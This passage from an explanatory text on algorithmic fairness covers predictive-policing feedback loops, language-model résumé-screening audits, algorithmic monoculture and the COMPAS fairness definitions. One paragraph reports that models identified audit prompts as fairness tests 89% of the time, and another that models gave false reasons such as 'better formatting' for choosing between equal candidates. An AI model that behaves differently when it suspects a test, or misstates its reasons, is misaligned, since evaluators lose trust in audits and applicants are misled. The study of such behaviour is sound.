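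In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse a milder rule than sending every patrol to the same place, which few police forces would do. Under this rule, each district's chance of a visit equals its share of the recorded incidents. They represent the records as an urn, with a red ball for each incident in Northside and a black ball for each one in Southside. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. With r red balls, b black balls and discovery rates λ<sub>N</sub> and λ<sub>S</sub>, the chance of adding a red ball is λ<sub>N</sub> × r/(r + b), and the chance of adding a black one is λ<sub>S</sub> × b/(r + b).

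If the discovery rates are equal, the chance that the next new ball is red is r/(r + b), which is Northside's current share. With 11 red balls and 10 black ones at the start, that share stays at 52% on average across runs. In any single run, it drifts and then settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 10. About a third of runs end below 42% or above 63%. The police never learn that the districts are alike, but neither district ends up with all the patrols.

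Unequal crime rates do lead to a runaway. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in Northside and an 11% chance in Southside. Ensign and colleagues treat patrols in proportion to crime as the goal, which would give Southside 52.4% of them. But once Southside has 52.4% of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is 54.8%, because Southside gets more visits and each visit is more likely to find something. When Southside's share of the balls reaches 54.8%, that chance rises to 57.1%. The researchers prove that Southside's share approaches 100%.

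The proof doesn't establish how long this would take. If both districts start with ten recorded incidents and one patrol goes out each day, then, ignoring chance, Southside will take nearly 800 years to accumulate twice as many incidents as Northside. The process is much faster when crime rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the police came to visit only the first region, which should have received 56.7% of the patrols.

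Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they also come from places the police aren't visiting. Suppose crime is equal and the police give reports and their own discoveries equal weight. If Northside gets 80% of the visits, it will supply only 60% of the new records, so the imbalance will shrink. If the discovery rates were instead 10% in Northside and 11% in Southside, Southside's long-run share would be 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. Both results assume that people in the two districts are equally likely to report a crime.

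Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discounts the discoveries police should expect simply because they were there. If Northside gets 90% of the visits, the police ignore a random 90% of the crimes they discover in Northside and 10% of those they discover in Southside. Over 1,000 days with a discovery rate of 10% in both districts, they would find 90 crimes in Northside and 10 in Southside, and keep 9 of each. The correction works only if every district gets some visits. Even then, if officers are quicker to make arrests in Northside than in Southside, the corrected records will still overstate Northside's crime relative to Southside's.

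### Testing the theory on real cities

*To Predict and Serve?* (Isaac and Lum, 2016) is the best-known study of feedback in policing. It examines PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will happen each day. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes, so each incident temporarily raises the predicted risk of another. The researchers fed Oakland's drug-crime records into the published algorithm and compared its predictions with estimates of drug use from public health data. Estimated drug use was similar across races, but according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the predictions would have led police to target Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

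This twofold gap shows that the algorithm reproduced a bias in the police records, but not that it enlarged the bias, because the comparison is with drug use rather than with the records. The evidence of a loop comes from a further simulation, in which patrols found additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm then recommended those places more and more. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, argues that this would happen even if the original records were representative.

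The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol's founders, however, ran an experiment with real patrols in Los Angeles. Human analysts chose where to patrol on some days, and the algorithm chose on others. The founders found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two sets of days. But the analysts may have had the same biases as the records, and the founders did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time.

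*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test. It simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting from real crime records, and compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recent crimes cluster. One hot-spot model used a month of records and the other at least a year. Each model ran 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes in the data (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the police learned of 40% of crimes from reports or relied on their own discoveries. Each day's discoveries and reports went into the next day's predictions.

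| Settings, out of eight, in which the disparity grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of policing between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in policing relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in average share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and setting, which suggests that feedback tends to concentrate patrols but does not always do so. Inequality usually grew fastest under PredPol, yet over the whole period it detected the largest share of crime in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in officers in five. A city that compared the programs after a few weeks might therefore prefer the one whose bias was growing fastest.

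The direction of the racial bias also varied. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Where a racial gap shrank, patrols had started out concentrated in neighbourhoods of one race and were moving towards those of the other, so a longer simulation might have reopened the gap in the opposite direction. Semsar and colleagues attribute some of these reversals to changes in where people reported crime.

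The Baltimore results depend on assumptions that real policing may not satisfy. The researchers treated the city's database as a complete record of crime and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. They describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes received fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. None of the eight settings gave the models complete data throughout, so it is hard to separate the effects of feedback from ordinary changes in crime over the year.

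Simulated officers go where the program sends them, and in the Baltimore simulation their chance of detecting a crime depended only on how many of them were in the neighbourhood. Real officers may ignore a prediction. They may also be more suspicious of the people they meet in a flagged area, which would strengthen the loop. But their presence may deter crime, leaving fewer incidents to record where they patrol, which would weaken the loop. Only data from real police forces could show which effect is larger.

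### Loops that pass through people

A system can also change what people do or believe, and their behaviour may then become its training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes two such loops on platforms that recommend videos, music or products. If recommendations are less accurate for one group of users, those users engage less, so the platform collects less data about them and its recommendations for them get worse. Creators who attract attention early are recommended more often, which brings them more attention. Neither loop requires prejudice, and even perfect predictions would not stop the second, because items at the top of a list get far more attention than those just below.

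In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) tested whether people absorb a system's bias. In one experiment, participants briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether they looked happier or sadder on average. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the faces as sad about 65% of the time, and new participants who saw its answers became more likely to answer "sad". The effect was stronger than when people saw other people's answers, partly because the network's bias was larger and partly because participants gave more weight to a computer's judgement. In another experiment, participants saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men, and became more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager.

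These were short tasks with little at stake, so they don't show whether a recruiter or a doctor would change in the same way, or for how long. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate system improved people's judgements, so the influence isn't always harmful. But users need to know when to distrust an answer, and a language model's stated confidence may not help them do so. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that several models expressed very similar confidence although their accuracy differed widely.

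A feedback loop can also form when developers train a new model on text or pictures that an older one produced. Suppose women outnumber men two to one in the original kitchen pictures, and each model squares the ratio of women to men in its training data. The first model will produce four women for every man. If each later model trains only on the previous model's pictures, the ratio will rise to 16 to 1 and then 256 to 1. If original pictures still make up half of every later training set, women's share of the training data will settle at about 81% instead of approaching 100%.

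Even a model that doesn't exaggerate bias can cause small groups to be lost by chance. A group that makes up 1% of a model's output has about a 5% chance of being missing from a sample of 300, and a new model trained only on that sample would learn nothing about the group. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on its predecessor's output and found that rare cases disappeared first. Their language models deteriorated much less when they kept 10% of the original human text in the training data. They measured output quality, not bias against social groups, but a minority's dialect or names could be among the rare cases.

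### When loops fade

A feedback loop fades if each round's disparity produces a smaller one in the next. If half of a 10-point gap carries over each time, the gap falls to 5 points, then 2.5, and soon becomes negligible. If 110% carries over, the gap doubles in about seven rounds. Residents' reports and original photographs reduce the share that carries over, because the system's earlier decisions did not produce them.

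Correcting the disparity once is not enough if the process that produced it continues. De Pasquale and colleagues make this point about recommendations, and it also applies to patrols. The police could reset both districts' records to ten incidents, but if they kept the same rule for sending patrols, an imbalance could build up again.

Mistakes are harder to detect in lending, because nobody can know whether Ruth would have repaid a loan she never received. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%, and believes that 25% of couriers default when the true figure is 15%. It refuses them all, gets no new records about them, and never discovers its mistake. If it believed 15% when the true figure was 25%, it would lend to couriers, see the defaults and correct its estimate. The loop therefore corrects errors about a group only when they favour it.

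The bank could test its estimate by lending to a few applicants whom its model would refuse. A hundred loans to randomly chosen couriers would usually be enough to distinguish a default rate of 15% from one of 25%. The bank loses £4,000 on a default and earns £1,000 on a repaid loan, so it would expect to lose £25,000 on the experiment if the true rate was 25%, as it originally estimated, and to gain £25,000 if the true rate was 15%.

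## Whom do language models disadvantage when they screen people?

Employers increasingly use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read job applications. An employer that rents a model can't see most of the text the model learned from, so it can't check that text for bias the way Ruth's bank could check its own loan records. Researchers therefore test the models by submitting applications and comparing the answers.

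### How a paired-résumé audit works

The method comes from economics. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under names common among white Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the callback rate by 2.1 percentage points.

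Researchers can run a cleaner test on a language model than on a recruiter. A recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names, but researchers can submit each version to a model separately, so that only the name differs. Suppose they submit 1,000 such pairs. If the model gives both versions in a pair the same answer, the name made no difference. If it calls back only the white-named version in 40 pairs and only the Black-named version in 20, the gap is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 percentage points. The gap would be the same if it called back only the white-named version in 400 pairs and only the Black-named version in 380, but the name would then have changed the outcome in 780 pairs rather than 60.

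In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe their early and much-cited 2024 audit of three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Most later audits test chat models, which instead answer a question about a candidate. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés and checked which versions were most similar to real job descriptions. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These percentages don't measure how large the differences were. The white names were also about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population, so part of the difference may come from how often a name appears in the training data.

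### Fourteen models and one question

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the largest paired audit of chat models so far. They tested 14 models from eight companies, released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies, they invented four pairs of candidates, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, job history, age and sex. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

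The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, called back only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no statistically significant gap. Testing 14 models raises the chance of a false alarm, and the two smallest of the nine gaps are no longer significant after a correction for this. The researchers also compared men with women in 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs per model, and found a similar pattern. The table shows six models for which they report both results.

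| Model | White minus Black callbacks, percentage points | Male minus female callbacks, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The net gap can hide how often the name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the 3.01-point gap in favour of Black names, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The Black-named candidate got the callback in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the white-named candidate in roughly 1,460. In some of them the model may have been reacting to any change in the text rather than to race, but either way many people of both races would have lost an interview because of their names.

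Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. Their evidence for the earlier generation comes from GPT-3.5 alone, and other audits of GPT-3.5 have reached different results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* reports that one study found extensive racial and gender bias in one version of the model, while another study of the same version found neither, though it did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. Gao and colleagues also say that GPT-3.5's gap exceeds the 1.6-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found for human recruiters, but that figure is adjusted for employer and occupation. The unadjusted human gap is 2.1 points, almost exactly the same as the model's.

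The test was also unlike most real screening. The researchers gave the models the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, but no description of the work, and turned off the reasoning that some newer models can do before they answer. A modest bias could also change a model's assessment of a candidate without changing its one-word answer. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and one model's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When they asked the same model for a yes or no, it still shortlisted the engineer every time.

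### Women, Black men and pay

Averages for a whole race can hide differences between men and women. Jiafu An and colleagues asked five models to score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned qualifications out of 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. GPT-3.5 gave Black women 0.38 points more than white men, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less.

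If half the applicants of each race are women, these numbers imply that Black applicants score on average only 0.07 points below white ones. An audit of race alone would therefore find almost no bias and miss the bias against Black men. In the failed lawsuits that Crenshaw analysed, the overlooked group was Black women. Even small differences in score matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, GPT-3.5's bias would lower a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and raise a Black woman's by 1.7.

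GPT-3.5 therefore favoured women in this experiment and men in the paired audit. The two studies used different résumés, prompts and forms of answer, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal. Newer models don't clearly repeat the penalty for Black men. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on choices between equally qualified candidates and found that white men tended to be the least likely to be chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose all four groups at nearly equal rates.

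A model that favours women in hiring may still recommend paying them less. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models each of 120 résumés and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The largest gap was in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, that model's gap was under 3 cents. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024.

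*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found a pay gap. The study used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

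The men's résumés also contained words such as "decisive" and the women's contained words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these ways. To separate the effect of these words from that of sex, the researchers ran a further test on 300 résumés and four models, using the same descriptions in both versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions explained the rest. If referees describe equally capable women as empathetic and men as decisive, the descriptions would also lower women's pay, which would be a form of indirect discrimination.

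Gerszberg and her co-authors speculate that models favour women for the job but not for the salary because they overcompensate when a question carries an obvious risk of bias. Alternatively, a model asked for a salary may predict what similar people earn, and women earn less on average. There is little evidence yet for either explanation.

### Dialect and caste

People also reveal their backgrounds by how they write. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used an existing dataset of 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar, and paraphrases in standard American English that other researchers had hired people to write. Three models rated the texts from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. On average, they rated the dialect lower on good traits and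 higher on bad ones than the paraphrases. The effect size was between 0.59 and 0.69 for being articulate, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large, and close to zero for determination.

The gap usually grew when a model saw both tweets at once. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by 52%. This matters for hiring because recruiters often want candidates ranked together rather than judged separately.

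Two of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, had favoured Black-sounding names in the paired audit. So a model can favour names associated with Black Americans and still penalise a dialect associated with them. When Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect each tweet was in, the side-by-side gap grew further for two of the three. This counts against the explanation that developers had trained the models to avoid bias only where race is obvious.

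The result applies less clearly to job applicants, because few people write résumés the way they write tweets, though they might write more like that in a chatbot interview. The people who paraphrased the tweets may also have made them more formal, in which case part of the effect is a response to informal writing rather than to the dialect. However, Keita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the dialect led models to suggest less prestigious jobs.

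In India, a surname can indicate caste, the hereditary group a person is born into. Roy and colleagues added 80 names to each of 210 résumés for 14 jobs, and compared surnames from castes and tribes that the constitution protects with other surnames. They found no significant overall difference in any of four models, but scores for the same résumé sometimes differed sharply between names. On one weakened résumé, a model gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname the researchers placed in the protected group, 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. On another, a different model gave "Sneha Yadav", also in the protected group, 78 points and "Sneha Jha" 55.

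The researchers chose these pairs after seeing the scores, and a few large differences in both directions are likely among thousands of comparisons. The examples are therefore better evidence of unstable scores than of caste bias. Earlier results are mixed. One study the paper cites found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another found no effect from changing the names in Indian interview transcripts.

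### When the order matters as much as the name

An audit's design can also affect its results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked cases in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher, but this difference was not significant after that correction. Further tests ruled out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places in the hiring rankings.

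The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their demographics. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, though given the margins of error, the true effects could be equal. Order had a much larger effect in the experiment by Roy and colleagues, but there it favored the résumé listed second. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first.

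An employer that always listed applicants alphabetically would therefore favor those with surnames near the start or the end of the alphabet, depending on the model and the prompt. Researchers can remove this effect from an audit by presenting each pair in both orders, and an employer could do the same.

The evidence on wording is less consistent. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rephrasing the instructions made no difference. They had first obtained a difference of 0.32 points that seemed to reverse the racial gap, but it arose because the Black-named and white-named candidates had different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

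Changing the job advertisement can have a larger effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models on advertisements with different vocabulary. Titles and language suggesting competition and dominance lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of candidates who weren't white. But the profiles stated each candidate's race or sex outright, which real applications seldom do, and they found in a further test that this label was the main cause.

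*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) added culture-fit language to prompts for three other models and found that racial and gender bias stayed very small. By contrast, Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. A 12-point gap is four times the largest racial gap in the 14-model audit. To know how its own screening system behaves, a company needs to test it with the prompts and advertisements it uses.

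Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In an audit, Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under names of different races. The models ranked them as equal every time, but when later asked in an open question what the request had been for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which suggests that the ties across race did not disguise a preference. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models called it a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no detectable racial penalty.

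### What changes after post-training

Pre-training a language model on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then uses examples of good answers, and often people's ratings of answers, to make the model more helpful and less offensive. Gao and his co-authors suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal they found, but they didn't compare any model before and after post-training.

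In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models with publicly available base and post-trained versions, each from a different developer. For 76 occupations that usually require a degree, they generated 760 contests, each with a vacancy and two suitable candidates. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to produce eight versions of each contest, covering Black and white, female and male, and younger and older applicants. Each model judged every version 20 times, ten times with the candidates in each order.

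The results on race partly support the explanation. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 favoured white candidates by 7.1 and 6.5 percentage points, and post-training almost eliminated Gemma's gap and slightly reversed Granite's. But across the other eight models, the average effect of post-training on the racial gap was close to zero. Post-training also shifted the models slightly in favour of women, largely because of one model.

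The change was more consistent for age. After post-training, the models were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call back older applicants. The shift went against older applicants in eight of the ten models, and Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point penalty. The other two, Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5, became slightly more favourable to older applicants. All ten post-trained models favoured the younger candidate, by 1.2 to 12.7 points.

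In the Olmo family of models, the researchers traced the change to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing candidates by their qualifications. The researchers don't identify which examples were responsible. Developers may have paid more attention to race and sex, which most audits test.

The experiment signalled age only through the graduation date. If two people have held the same jobs but one graduated 20 years earlier, a recruiter might wonder what that person did with the extra time, so some of the penalty could be a response to apparently slow progress. *Minimal But Conditional* had a similar problem with the opposite result. Its models favoured candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of the effect came from how the researchers had constructed the résumés. An employer that penalized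 earlier graduation dates would still disadvantage older applicants, whatever the model was responding to.

### When many employers use the same model

Kline, Rose and Walters found that discrimination by human recruiters varied widely between companies, so an applicant whom one company rejected because of race might have a better chance at another. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same or similar models, could remove much of that variation. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop.

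One supplier may serve thousands of employers. According to Gao and colleagues, nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, which is now being sued for discrimination. Different suppliers' models may also produce similar results because their developers train them on similar text. Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily make the decisions more varied. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people followed a biased system's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

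Bone and colleagues used their ten models to estimate how often the same person would be rejected everywhere, an outcome called systemic exclusion. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. About 1% of candidates would have met this definition if each model had picked winners at random and independently of the others, and about 50% would have if all ten had always agreed. The actual figure was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

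Most of the increase has a legitimate explanation. Competent recruiters should agree when one applicant is clearly better qualified than another, and post-training made the models' decisions depend more on qualifications. Measures of how well a candidate's degree, skills and previous jobs matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' decisions and 16.5% after post-training. Race, sex and age explained only about 1.5% before and 1.6% after. The models' agreement about candidates' overall merits also rose about four times as much as their agreement about which demographic groups to favour.

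But exclusion rates differed among the eight demographic groups, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% after post-training. Age accounted for most of the difference, with an average rate of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training widened the gap between the most and least excluded groups from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and by that measure it made inequality worse, as the researchers say. But the ratio between the two groups' rates fell from about 2.9 to about 1.8, because exclusion rose for every group.

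These figures don't measure how many people would be unable to find work, because all ten models compared each candidate with the same single rival. A real applicant meets different competitors for every job, and some may be weaker than others. The design also gives the ten models equal weight, but if one supplier dominates the market, its errors will matter far more than the average agreement between models.

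### When does an arbitrary rejection wrong someone?

Suppose Ruth applies for driving jobs at ten firms. She is a good driver, but each firm wrongly rejects 10% of good drivers for reasons unrelated to the work, such as an unusual phrase in a résumé. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated to each other, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, it is one in ten. She can expect one wrongful rejection on average in both cases, but monoculture here concentrates the rejections on fewer people.

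Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when they repeatedly exclude the same people. A single arbitrary rejection need not wrong the person rejected. Human recruiters have always used some good criteria, some bad and some pointless, and someone rejected for a pointless reason by one recruiter can try the next. When one algorithm replaces thousands of recruiters, the same pointless criterion can shut a person out of a large part of the job market. This can also happen if different algorithms learn from the same data. Statistics about groups may not reveal it, because a system could make as many mistakes about women as about men while always making them about the same individuals.

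The claim about single rejections is more convincing for jobs than for some other decisions. If two equally good drivers apply for one vacancy, the employer may as well pick one at random, and the other has no complaint. But if someone meets every legal condition for a disability benefit and an official refuses it for no good reason, even a single refusal wrongs that person, who was entitled to the money. Creel and Hellman can accept this, since they say only that an isolated arbitrary decision *need not* wrong anyone.

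The problem may be that someone loses most of her opportunities for no good reason, rather than the repetition itself. Suppose a town has only one haulage firm, and it rejects Ruth because of the same phrase in her résumé. She has lost every driving job within reach after a single decision, and her complaint seems just as strong as if ten firms had rejected her. If the loss of opportunities is what matters, repetition is the usual way it happens, and monoculture makes it more likely.

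A shared model may also be better than the people it replaces. Suppose ten recruiters each reject 30% of good drivers by mistake, independently of one another. A driver who applied to all ten would be wrongly rejected three times on average, but only about six good drivers in a million would be rejected by all of them. If all ten firms used a model that wrongly rejected just 5% of good drivers, the average would fall to half a rejection, but that 5% would be rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman give a reason to consider this a serious harm. That doesn't necessarily make the recruiters better, especially for drivers who have time to apply to only one or two firms.

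The argument covers only part of the exclusion that Bone et al. measured. Rejecting somebody who is less qualified isn't arbitrary, no matter how many employers do it. Rejecting somebody for being old is objectionable even if only one employer does it, although monoculture makes the harm worse. The argument adds the most when a rejection reflects neither the person's qualifications nor a protected attribute.

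Language models do make choices of that kind. When Castleman and colleagues let models call two equally qualified candidates equal, most of the models still picked one of them more than 10% of the time. Some of the reasons they gave were false, such as "better formatting" for résumés with similar formatting. For Creel and Hellman's argument to apply, the cause of such a choice also has to follow the applicant from one employer to the next. An unusual phrase does, because applicants tend to send much the same résumé to everyone, but an applicant's place in the list usually changes from firm to firm.

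## What are the competing definitions of fairness, and why do they conflict?

The modern debate about fair algorithms started with COMPAS, a tool that US courts and agencies use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

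ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and searched public records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending in its main comparison.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
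| Base rate (arrested again) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded from COMPAS's error rates that the tool was biased against Black people. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black ones.

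Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants of either race went on to reoffend. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Among people with low scores, however, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again.

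Both sides' figures were correct, and ProPublica's tables contain both sets. The two sides disagreed about which figures had to be equal for the tool to be fair.

Some critics also thought that ProPublica should have counted only high scores as flags, but on that definition Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a more serious problem in the data. ProPublica had applied the two-year cutoff incorrectly, which left in too many reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, so the extra reoffenders don't affect it.

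A new arrest is also not the same as a new offence. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, as in Northside, every row of the table except the first and third could mislead.

### Four ways to compare groups

In the definitions below, Y = 1 means a person has the outcome, and F = 1 means the system flags that person. S is the person's score, and G is the person's group, either a or b. P(F = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the system flags someone, given that the person is in group a.

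Statistical parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)

COMPAS fails statistical parity, with rates of 59% and 35%. The formula doesn't include the actual outcome, Y, so an employer can check statistical parity without knowing who would have done the job well. For the same reason, an employer would pass if it interviewed the best-qualified 20% of men and a random 20% of women.

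Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, this compares false positive rates. With y = 1, it compares the shares of people with the outcome whom the system flags, which equal one minus the false negative rates. ProPublica applied this standard. Other authors call it error rate balance or separation.

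Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, reverses the question and starts from the flag:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b)

COMPAS comes close to this for race, but not for sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

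Calibration within groups applies to scores instead of flags. For every score s and every group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so its defenders tested the weaker condition that each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

Calibration doesn't guarantee equal predictive value. Suppose a lender flags everyone with a risk above 20%. In one group, everyone flagged has a risk of 30%. In the other, half of those flagged have a risk of 30% and half have a risk of 70%. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the predictive values will be 30% and 50%. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that scores distinguish between people in the same group. When Ruth's bank knew only who was a courier, it correctly gave every courier a score of 25% and every salaried applicant 15%, and those scores were calibrated for both groups.

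These four have many variations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey by the philosopher Brian Hedden that covers eleven statistical measures, several of them closely related.

### Comparing individuals and imagined alternatives

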